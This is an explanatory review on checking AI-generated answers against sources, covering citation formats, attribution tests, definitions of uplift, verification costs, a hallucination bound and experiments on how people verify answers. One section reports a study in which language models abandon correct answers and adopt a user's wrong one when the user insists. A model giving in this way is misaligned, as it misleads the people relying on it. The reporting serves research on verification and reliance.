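# Checking Synthesised AI Answers Against Retrieved Facts, and Measuring What Generation Adds

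## What retrieved facts, synthesised answers and uplift are

A large language model is a program that writes text after training on a very large body of earlier writing. People ask such models for answers, summaries, reports and plans, and whoever receives the output has to decide whether to rely on it. A retrieved fact is something a named source states and the model quotes or closely paraphrases, so a reader can check it by opening the source. A synthesised answer is one the model produces by combining several sources, drawing an inference from them or adding something of its own. No single source states the result, so checking it takes more than finding the right page. Researchers also ask how much either kind of output adds to what a person could have managed without the model. They usually call this addition uplift.

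Suppose a chatbot says that Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, is 5,268 kilometres in diameter. A reader can check this within seconds against Cool Cosmos' *What is the largest moon in the Solar System?*, a page on an astronomy site at the California Institute of Technology, which gives the same figure. NASA's *Ganymede Facts* gives about 5,260 kilometres. Both pages also give 3,270 miles, which converts to roughly 5,263 kilometres, so rounding probably explains the difference.

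*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) uses the question about the moon as a worked example, along with a question about whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and the 2006 film *Joy Division* come from the same country. The film question has four short source passages, none of which contains the answer. One gives Enrique Dawi as the director of the first film, and another gives his nationality as Argentine. The other two give Reg Traviss as the director of the second film and his nationality as British. The answer "no" follows from the four passages together, so a reader who wants to confirm it has to collect them and check that, combined, they support it.

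### How a model comes by an answer

A model can answer from whatever training has encoded in its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, calls this the parametric route. The model looks nothing up, so there is no retrieved page for a reader to open. It may still write out a reference, but that comes from the parameters too.

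The alternative is to give the model text to work from when the question arrives. In retrieval-augmented generation, the most common arrangement, a search step fetches documents and adds them to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer with both available. Google describes a version of this for developers who build on its Gemini models. The developer's application sends the user's prompt, and the model determines whether a web search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a response, which the system returns with citations attached to the text. The model can still draw on its training after fetching pages, so a single sentence can mix what the pages contain with what the parameters encode, and its wording will not show which is which.

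Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard retrieval-augmented generation does not link sentences to documents, so developers who want citations have to add a mechanism that does. Of the 126 approaches in the survey that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve before writing, 18% write first and then look for supporting sources, 4% search while writing, and 20% use documents the user supplies.

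The order matters to anyone who takes a citation as a record of where an answer came from. A source found after the answer was written may support a sentence without having contributed to it, yet its bracketed number looks the same to the reader. Worledge and colleagues note that some citations in Google's Gemini are found this way, whereas their own test systems cite passages that both contributed to the answer and support it.

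### Five points between quoting and composing

Answers depart from their sources to varying degrees, and Worledge and colleagues identify five operating points along this range. They divide an answer into units, usually sentences, and pair each unit *u* with the set *Q* of source quotes that it cites. The points differ in the logical relation between *Q* and *u*. In the table, a double arrow means that *Q* and *u* convey the same information, and a single arrow means that *Q* implies *u* but may contain more information.

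| Operating point | Condition | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* = *q*, a single quote | Show a passage from the source |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and every quote stands word for word inside *u* | Join quotes with a few words of its own, outside the quotation marks |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Reword, without adding or dropping information |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Reword, drop information and draw conclusions |
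| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u* | All of this, and add claims that have no citation |

A conventional search engine sits at the extractive end because it returns snippets and leaves the synthesis to the user. A chatbot that gives no citations sits at the abstractive end. Any answer it gives meets the condition in the last row, because it has no cited claims. The paper places commercial answer engines somewhere around the entailed and abstractive points, though this is a guess because their inner workings are not public. A sentence that meets one condition also meets all the looser ones below it, so the useful label is the strictest one that fits.

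For the film question, an extractive output is a list of passages that the user has to compare. The quoted version joins the four quotes together, and the paraphrased version says the same in smoother prose. The entailed version is the first to answer the question. It begins with "No" and names an Argentine director and a British one.

These conditions are strict, and the paper's own examples do not quite meet them. The paraphrased version says Dawi "was recognized for" contributions to Argentine cinema, but the quote describes Dawi only as an Argentine director and screenwriter. The entailed version cites three of the four quotes and omits the one that says Dawi is Argentine. The three cited quotes establish that the film was Argentine, but not that Dawi was. The conclusion is correct and follows from all four quotes together, but not from the three cited.

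Retrieved facts cover the extractive, quoted and paraphrased points, but nothing uncited at the abstractive point. At the entailed point, some statements are retrieved facts and others are not, because a statement can be entailed by dropping information or by drawing a conclusion. "Ganymede is larger than the planet Mercury" is a sentence on the Cool Cosmos page with the diameter cut, so the page plainly states it. The verdict on the two directors is also entailed, but it appears in none of the passages.

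When an answer quotes a source, the reader only has to check that the quote has not been taken out of context. When it rewords the source, the reader must also compare meanings. Worledge and colleagues measured this with human annotators, who found more abstractive answers more useful but slower to verify.

### Support and truth

All five points concern the relation between a sentence and its sources. The standard test for that relation comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source *P* with it and an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". From here on, a source supports a statement if the two pass this test.

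A statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply the test. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is or when he was 25. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this fuller sentence an explicature, and it is the one to test. Annotators therefore first judge, without seeing the source, whether they can tell what the output means. They then open the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the output. An output fails if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context or changes even a slight detail.

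The test does not require the source to state the claim explicitly. The passage on Harrison gives a birth date of 25 February 1943 and a release date of November 1968, but no age. Working out his age takes only a simple subtraction, so "according to" still sounds right. Rashkin and colleagues offer a harder case. Suppose the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the output says that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the statement a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions, which the source specifies only for the first. People have different background knowledge and may reasonably disagree about whether the source supports the statement. A synthesised answer can therefore be fully supported, but the more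 inference it contains, the more room there is for such disagreement.

The test does not check whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues decline to judge factuality and describe checking against a known source as a "necessary but not sufficient" step towards good output. Worledge and colleagues assume, within reason, that the pages they retrieve from Google are trustworthy and current, and leave the evaluation of sources to later work. That is a sensible way to divide up a research problem, but whether the source is right can be what matters to a user.

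A source may be false. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described publishing an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim. An answer that cited the page would have passed the "according to" test. Counting sources would not have helped much either. A Business Insider reporter tried to take first place with a rival article but failed, and Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated the original claim, including Germain's own BBC article explaining that it was untrue.

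A source that was accurate when published can also become outdated. *The secrets of Jupiter's tiny new moons* (Davis, 2023) put the number of Jupiter's confirmed moons at 92. NASA's *Jupiter Moons* now lists 115. A model that cites the older article for the current number gives a wrong answer, even though its source supports it.

Poor selection of sources is harder to catch, because each citation may be accurate. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some type. About 44% of its answers cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. The citation is accurate, because the post does rank the company first, but readers need to know what independent reviewers thought, and they can't learn that from the cited page.

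A statement can also be true without being supported by its source. One reference answer in the data that Rashkin and colleagues examined correctly dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but it counts as unsupported because the passage supplied as its source doesn't contain the date. They also examined news summaries written by journalists. Of those that annotators could understand on their own, only 54% were fully supported by the articles they summarised. The researchers suspect that the journalists had relied on things their readers already knew, or on a headline or picture that accompanied the article.

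### Correct, new and helpful

People who praise a model's output often don't distinguish between whether it is correct, whether it is new, and whether it enables someone to do what they otherwise could not. Each question needs its own comparison. A test of correctness compares the output with the world. A test of novelty compares it with a stated body of earlier text or knowledge, and the choice of that body can determine the result. For example, the verdict on the two film directors is new relative to the four passages but would not surprise a historian of Argentine cinema. A test of uplift compares people who have the model with people who have a stated alternative, usually an internet search.

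An output can do well on one comparison and badly on the next. In a test by Rashkin and colleagues, a small language model had to describe a table of the baseball player Manny Trillo's career statistics. It misread the columns and credited Trillo with 1,562 stolen bases, which was his number of hits. The error presumably makes the claim new to the literature on baseball. Conversely, the answer about Ganymede's diameter is correct but gives almost no uplift to anyone with a search engine.

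A language model can help people without producing new knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students worked through patient cases, half of them with a language model. All the diseases were already in the textbooks. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% in the control group. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

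Uplift has the least settled meaning of the three terms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how organisations use it differently. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, apply the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses it similarly, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define a method. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant differences between successive versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The word also suggests improvement, but an experiment may find that a model made no difference or made people perform worse. It is therefore safer to define uplift as a change in what people achieve, which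 can be zero or negative.

"Uplift" also means little until one specifies who is getting the help and what they would have used instead. For dangerous uses, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says the notion becomes clearer once researchers describe the actor, including their motives and resources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that the control group in such studies often has basic internet access but no AI. Uplift is then measured against what a person could already find, which is a more demanding comparison than what the person already knew.

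Uplift is also a weaker condition than complementarity. As *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) explains, a person and a machine are complementary if together they outperform both the person alone and the machine alone, whereas uplift requires only that they outperform the person alone. The rheumatology students' gains would therefore count as uplift even if the model alone would have diagnosed the patients better than the students did with its help.

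## Why a synthesised claim can cost more to check: the theory

A reader who checks a claim against sources may have to find the evidence, compare it with the claim, judge any inference that connects the two, and look for what the answer left out. A retrieved fact requires only the first two steps. To confirm Ganymede's diameter, for example, the reader opens a page and compares two numbers. A synthesised claim can require all four steps, and it is often hard to tell when the search for omissions is finished.

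Checking a scientific paper takes the same work on a larger scale. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, Ma (2026) lists what a reader has to do to find out whether a paper is reliable: identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. Ma argues that most of the work often goes into judging validity, because that requires nearly all of these steps. An author starts with something like a graph that links claims to evidence and assumptions. Writing it up as prose drops many of the links, and each reader has to rebuild them. An AI system may also write the prose without any such graph, so the reader tries to reconstruct an argument that never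 existed.

Ma argues for this but offers no measurements. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates what it costs AI agents to fact-check misinformation written by language models. An article by Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents to generate and 17.89 cents to check, or 13 times as much. For GPT-5.4 the ratio was 13.6. Web searches for evidence made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost. With the cheapest generators the ratio passed 100, largely because an article cost only about a tenth of a cent to write.

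The search for evidence can also end without a verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited the claims of four AI research systems on three tasks, with a fixed budget for each audit. Of 162 claims about earlier work, seven did not match the evidence they cited, and another 46 could not be settled from the available records. A larger budget might have settled some of those 46.

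### Four look-ups and a comparison

To confirm that the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from different countries, a reader has to look up each film's director and each director's nationality, which makes four look-ups, and compare the two countries. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader judges each look-up correctly 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance of getting all four right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten look-ups it would be about 60%. To have a 95% chance of getting all four right, the reader would need to judge each one correctly about 98.7% of the time.

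The 81% figure assumes that errors are independent, but they often have a common cause. A reader who finds the wrong film called *Joy Division* will get the director wrong and then look up the nationality of the wrong person. When errors cluster like this, they make fewer answers wrong overall. With four look-ups that are each 95% reliable, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do, so 81% is close to the worst case. But clustered errors are also harder to notice, because the wrong director and that person's nationality are consistent with each other.

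The verdict can also be right when a look-up is wrong. Someone who mistakes the British director for an Irishman still concludes, correctly, that the directors come from different countries. If both directors had been British, the same mistake would have reversed the verdict. The effect of a wrong look-up depends on the inference that uses it, and the multiplication ignores this.

Automatic checkers that split a claim into parts also need more time and computing power as the number of parts grows, because each part needs its own search for evidence and its own check (*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, 2026). According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), mistakes in splitting the claim or labelling the parts can carry over into the verdict on the whole claim, and studies disagree on whether splitting helps at all.

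### What checking fact by fact leaves open

Researchers call the smallest parts of a text atomic facts, meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker could judge every atomic fact correctly and still miss how the facts relate to one another, what the text omits, and whether the text is right when it says something does not exist.

The order of sentences can suggest a cause. "The company cut its prices. Sales rose" suggests that the cut worked. Reversing the sentences removes that suggestion, but the atomic facts stay the same. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) calls this a blind spot of checkers that split texts up, and introduces a benchmark of texts made misleading without any invented facts. Checking that a claim is logically compatible with the facts does not solve the problem. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable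 Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence that leads readers to think John broke up with Marilyn because of a fight. If John had already decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is compatible with the facts but still misleads. Emphasis can also mislead, as when an answer about a medicine spends four sentences on its benefits and half a sentence on a dangerous side effect, even if every statement is correct.

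*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers under which splitting a claim into atomic facts preserves its truth. It adds that even a method that preserved truth might lose what the original wording implied.

When an answer omits something, the checker has no sentence to look up. The "according to" test of support catches some omissions, since an output fails if it drops important context from its source, but it can't detect that the model left out a source entirely. A reader checking whether an answer about a drug ignored the three largest trials has to learn from elsewhere that those trials exist, which means doing much of the research that the answer was supposed to save.

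Claims of absence, such as "no study has shown that X causes Y", are about everything a search did not turn up. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when finding nothing justifies the answer "no". The evidence must be complete for the scope it covers, and the question must fall entirely within that scope. If either condition fails, the right answer is "unknown".

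In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The reader sees the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase, in three versions of the case. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it shows the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, because the search may have missed something. If it is the complete index of the main track, the answer is also unknown, because such a paper could have been in another track.

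For "no study has shown", *S(q)* includes every study ever done, perhaps even unpublished ones and those in languages the reader doesn't know. No index covers them all. A single study is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it means searching the whole literature and then arguing that the search was thorough. A reader can't safely leave that judgement to the model, either. Min and colleagues tested three families of language models and found that they often treated partial evidence as if it covered the question, especially when the wording only implied that the evidence was partial.

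People who build tests for language models face the same difficulty. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to concepts that do not exist, but a further web search flagged 4.6% of its supposedly non-existent concepts as real. Removing them did not change the findings.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia entries written by a model, guards against overconfidence by requiring a verdict of "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not address a claim. This rule is sensible when the evidence is a handful of web pages, but it would be too cautious for an official list of a country's presidents, where a missing name does show that the person never held the office.

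### Answers that carry a certificate

Although synthesis has added to the work of checking in the cases so far, some generated answers are far easier to check than to find because they come with a certificate. This is extra material, such as a proof or a pair of factors, that lets a checker confirm an answer without redoing the work that produced it.

To show by hand that 8,633 is not a prime number, a person can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, succeeding only at the twenty-fourth, which is 89. If an answer supplies the factors, "8,633 = 89 × 97", checking it takes only one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. A computer can multiply two numbers of a hundred digits or more almost instantly, but recovering them from their product may take an enormous amount of computing. The factors would be equally good evidence if a model had guessed them or was wrong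 about everything else.

Certificates can settle even some claims of absence. Euclid's proof shows that there is no largest prime, and a reader can check the proof without inspecting infinitely many numbers. A claim that "no study has shown" something has no such proof, because the study could be in a journal that nobody searched.

The AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, 2025). A sudoku may take a long time to fill in, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Answering a question from the BrowseComp benchmark may require searching hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer is often quick to check against the question's conditions. Other tasks take about as much work to verify as to solve. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means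 adding them again.

Wei also gives cases in which an answer is harder to check than to propose. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Much of what people ask a chatbot to synthesise, such as health advice or a market forecast, is closer to the diet than to the sudoku in how hard it is to check.

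One of Wei's examples is less convincing. Wei says that engineers take years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. But a layperson can check only part of that, such as whether the photographs load, and not whether the site stores passwords safely or will stay up when a million people visit at once.

A task may be hard to check because nobody has defined what would count as a solution. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two problems. The first is to count all the ways of making a logical formula true. The method is easy to describe (try every assignment and count those that work) but very slow. Faster computers would help, but as far as anyone knows, there is no short proof that the resulting number is correct. The second problem is to choose the fridge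 that best serves the buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't easily verify a recommendation here either, and faster computers would do little to help, because nobody can state exactly what criteria the best fridge would have to meet.

People can sometimes create a quick check where none existed. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics competitions and test cases for programs. Someone has to prepare these in advance, but each new answer is then quick to check. This helps when many answers need checking, but does little for a one-off question. Ma proposes a similar aid for science, called "blueprints", which set out a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions as an explicit graph. These would make an argument easier to inspect, but they are weaker than certificates, because outside mathematics a reader still has to judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim.

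Releasing more material isn't always enough either. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They also found claims easier to audit where results had to pass an outside check, such as a proof checker or an executable test, to count.

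### When a cheap check exists

It matters to the reader, then, whether a claim is easy to check, and a retrieved claim is not always easier to check than a generated one. A model may generate the factors of 8,633, for example, and anyone can confirm them by multiplying. It may also retrieve the claim "No study has shown that X causes Y" by copying it from a review article. The reader can quickly confirm that the claim appears in the article, but that doesn't make it any easier to find out whether the claim is true.

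A synthesised claim is often easy to check when it depends on arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that links financial claims to filed data and passes the calculation to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

The effort needed to check synthesised answers also varies widely among answers of the same type. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied when language models give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. They treat the effort of checking as a property of the claim. In a logic puzzle, one clue may be enough to rule out "the Dane owns the dog", or ruling it out may require combining many. The researchers used a solver to find the smallest number of clues that refutes the claim in each puzzle.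 They then wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzles. In each pair, one clue refuted the user's answer to one question, while refuting the answer to the other took at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues.

Eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations about the one-clue questions, 29.7% of those about the harder questions, and 1.3% of those about ordinary facts. All the puzzle answers are synthesised, since none appears in the clues, but some were much easier to check than others.

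The effort needed to check a claim also depends on who is checking. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle themselves and 3.5% when they could. Two of the models also ran with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any reasoning item. These percentages do not carry over to people, since the checkers were all language models. The definition of checking effort still applies, because a person also has to combine the clues.

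### Errors in generating and errors in judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also shows mathematically that the worse a model is at telling valid statements from errors, the higher its minimum rate of generating errors.

They take a finite set of plausible strings of text and divide it into valid strings *V* and errors *E*. A base model, meaning one that has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training, assigns each string *x* a probability *p̂*(*x*). Its generative error rate, err, is the probability that a string it produces belongs to *E*. The researchers then turn the same model into a judge. It accepts a string as valid if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution *p*, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly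 at random. The judge's misclassification rate on this mixture is errᵢᵢᵥ, where the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid". The result is:

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. If *A* is the set of strings the judge accepts, δ is the absolute difference between *p̂*(*A*), the probability that the model generates a string in *A*, and *p*(*A*), the probability that a string drawn from the training distribution is in *A*.

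The inequality follows from the definitions. Because the test mixture is half valid strings and half errors, 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ equals the share of valid strings that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The model assigns each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted cannot exceed the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid strings rejected is 1 − *p*(*A*), which is within δ of the probability that the model generates a string outside *A*. Any such string is either an error or a valid string with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the total probability of these valid strings is at most |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

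For example, when a model is asked for someone's birthday, two responses are valid, the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong. In the version of the theorem that covers questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, which here is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge misclassifies 20% of the test items, the model's error rate must be at least 39.5% minus δ.

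Such failures are likely when the facts follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. No algorithm could learn to do that from the pictures. Spelling, by contrast, follows consistent patterns, and spelling errors disappear as models grow. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

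The result assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to push error rates higher. The bound is informative only when δ is small and errors greatly outnumber valid responses. They argue that the standard objective for training base models tends to make δ small, but later training can change that. They also reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate. A system that answered from a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never produce an error of this kind.

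The theorem compares two error rates of the same model. It doesn't cover the time or resources either task takes, so it doesn't prove that checking is easier than generating. It also gives only a lower bound on the generation error rate, so a model that judges well could still generate many errors.

The judge in the theorem uses only the probability that the model assigns to a string, whereas a human checker can also open a source, multiply two factors or ask a colleague. People also face a different mix of errors. Half of the judge's test consists of errors drawn uniformly at random, but readers see errors that the model produced, which may be harder to spot. Experiments are needed to measure how well people catch these errors and how long it takes.

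## Experiments with people checking AI answers

Researchers studying how people check AI answers usually measure how long the checking takes, how many errors people catch and how often they accept the answer. These measures have to be interpreted together, because a change that saves time can also make people miss more errors. In most of the experiments, researchers give participants a source and ask whether it supports the answer. The results therefore show how well people compare texts, but not whether the source is true or whether people would have found it themselves.

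### Time to verify in different formats

Worledge and colleagues tested how an answer's format affects the work of checking it. They took 480 questions from four collections: real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, and requests for medical advice. Seven systems answered the questions. The researchers built five of them, one for each operating point between quoting and composing. The sixth paired GPT-4 with Google's Vertex service, which looked for citations after GPT-4 had written its answer, and the seventh was Google's Gemini.

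To make their own five systems comparable, the researchers had GPT-4 write a quoted answer from source passages and then rewrite it in paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. Thirty-one screened annotators from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk rated the answers for fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the cited sources together supported everything in each sentence. The time this judgment took is the "time to verify". Because some people read faster than others, the researchers divided each time by the same annotator's average for sentences from quoted answers, so a score of 2 means a sentence took that person twice as long as a quoted one usually did. No annotator checked citations for the same question in two formats, since familiarity would have made the second check faster.

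Paraphrasing alone added more than 40% to the checking time. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took the longest to check, about three times as long as quoted ones. Citation coverage, the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by their citations, was 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex, less than half the figure for the extractive outputs, and 15.0% for Gemini.

Annotators rated abstractive outputs up to 200% more useful than extractive ones. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average can rise that much only if every rating goes from 1 to 3, so the researchers probably rescaled the scores first. The direction is clear, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. On the medical and multi-page questions, annotators found paraphrased answers about as useful as quoted ones, so the rewording took up their time for no visible benefit. Entailed answers did better, probably because they could leave out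 irrelevant details and state a conclusion.

The threefold slowdown has several possible causes besides abstraction. GPT-4 with Vertex averaged 3.14 citations per cited sentence, against 1.19 for quoted answers, so annotators had more to read. Its citations came from a search for matching text after the answer was written, and they were more often irrelevant. Only 14 of the 31 annotators rated this system and Gemini, about a month after the first round, although they also rated quoted answers again as a new baseline. The number of citations can't fully explain the slowdown, because Gemini never gave more than one per sentence and still took longer to check than any of the researchers' own systems. Unsupported claims can't fully explain it either, because it also appeared among fully supported sentences.

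The comparison between quoting and paraphrasing is cleaner because both formats used the same quotes and had similar numbers of citations (1.19 and 1.33 per cited sentence). But the instructions told annotators they could trust every quotation to be word for word, because the software had matched it against the source. Someone using an ordinary chatbot would have to check the wording too, which would reduce the advantage of quotation.

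People took at least as long to check whole entailed or abstractive answers as whole quoted ones, even though the quoted answers were longer. Entailed answers averaged 33 words and quoted ones 57. This comparison is noisier than the one for single sentences, and it includes only answers in which every sentence had a citation.

Gaps in support were also harder to spot in the entailed answers. About 10% of sentences in quoted answers lacked full support, and two-thirds of those had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, about 15% of sentences lacked full support, and two-thirds of those cited sources that supported only part of the claim. A reader has to check each citation to discover that.

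The scores of individual systems are now mostly of historical interest. Gemini's score, for example, is for a feature of its website in August and September 2024. The comparison of formats is likely to stay relevant for longer, because rewording adds to the reader's work however good the model is. Worledge and colleagues did not test whether citations help people notice false claims.

### Links and highlights

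People checking an answer spend part of their time finding the right place in the source, so a more exact link should help. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method for text based on tables and other structured data. Instead of writing a number, the model writes a reference to a table cell, and a separate program fills in the value. A reader who hovers over "30" in a report on a basketball game can see which statistic it is. The model can also write a calculation, such as adding the points from the first two quarters to get the half-time score, and the reader can still trace both inputs.

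Sixty people each checked four game summaries against the statistics, two with links and two without. The researchers had put errors in some summaries by changing one number by at most two. With links, people took 20% less time on average and caught errors just as often. They also felt 5% more confident, although they were no more accurate.

The planted errors were all wrong numbers, the kind of error that is easiest to spot with such links. A claim that a player "turned the game around" can't be linked to any cell. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correctly linked number can still be wrong.

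*HoT* (2025) tested "highlighted chain of thought", a method in which the model repeats the question, marks the key facts in it, and marks where its reasoning uses them. 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with the highlights and some without. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. They raised the students' accuracy on right answers from 79% to 84%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72% to 55%, not much better than guessing.

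On these averages, highlights increase overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But a person whose job is to catch errors would miss 45% of them with highlights, instead of 28% without. SymGen may have avoided this problem because its links send the reader to the table, whereas a highlight marks text that the model wrote and can make that text look as if someone has already checked it. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

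### The full article, a few passages or an explanation

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material. They had a language model extract five details, such as the location of a study and its main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The model also wrote plausible wrong answers, which the researchers mixed in so that about 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. They divided 162 people into three equal groups. One group could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

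| Supporting material | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the two columns before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

The explanations saved 20 seconds per answer, but people who saw them caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups. This barely shows in overall accuracy, where the differences were not statistically significant. By the same arithmetic, people who saw explanations accepted about 98% of the right answers, against 91% with the PDF, which nearly made up for all the wrong answers they let through. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though they trusted the explanations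 no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

The design made it hard for this group to do well. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes produced an argument against a wrong one. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. These participants could not open the article, so they had little chance of catching an error when the explanation supported it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided explanations than about explanations in general.

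For short answers, such as a location, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, people with the PDF were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. People with the three passages also scored lower than the PDF group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Irons and colleagues call the lists and summaries "synthesized", though each drew on only one article, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The results fit the idea that a few passages are enough to check a single fact but may leave out part of what a summary depends on.

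In a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Its answers could be right or wrong, and could come with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

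Checking is optional in everyday use, as it was for the participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), who could open links, search the web or do neither. How often they checked depended on how the interface displayed the model's uncertainty. One participant did not check the sources because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information", even though gaps in support are hardest to see in synthesised answers.

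### Checking against the web

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing truth. They asked people to search the web and judge whether sentences from Google's chatbot, then named Bard, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers it gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the correct verdict on each sentence. This is still a human judgement, but it does not depend on one supplied source.

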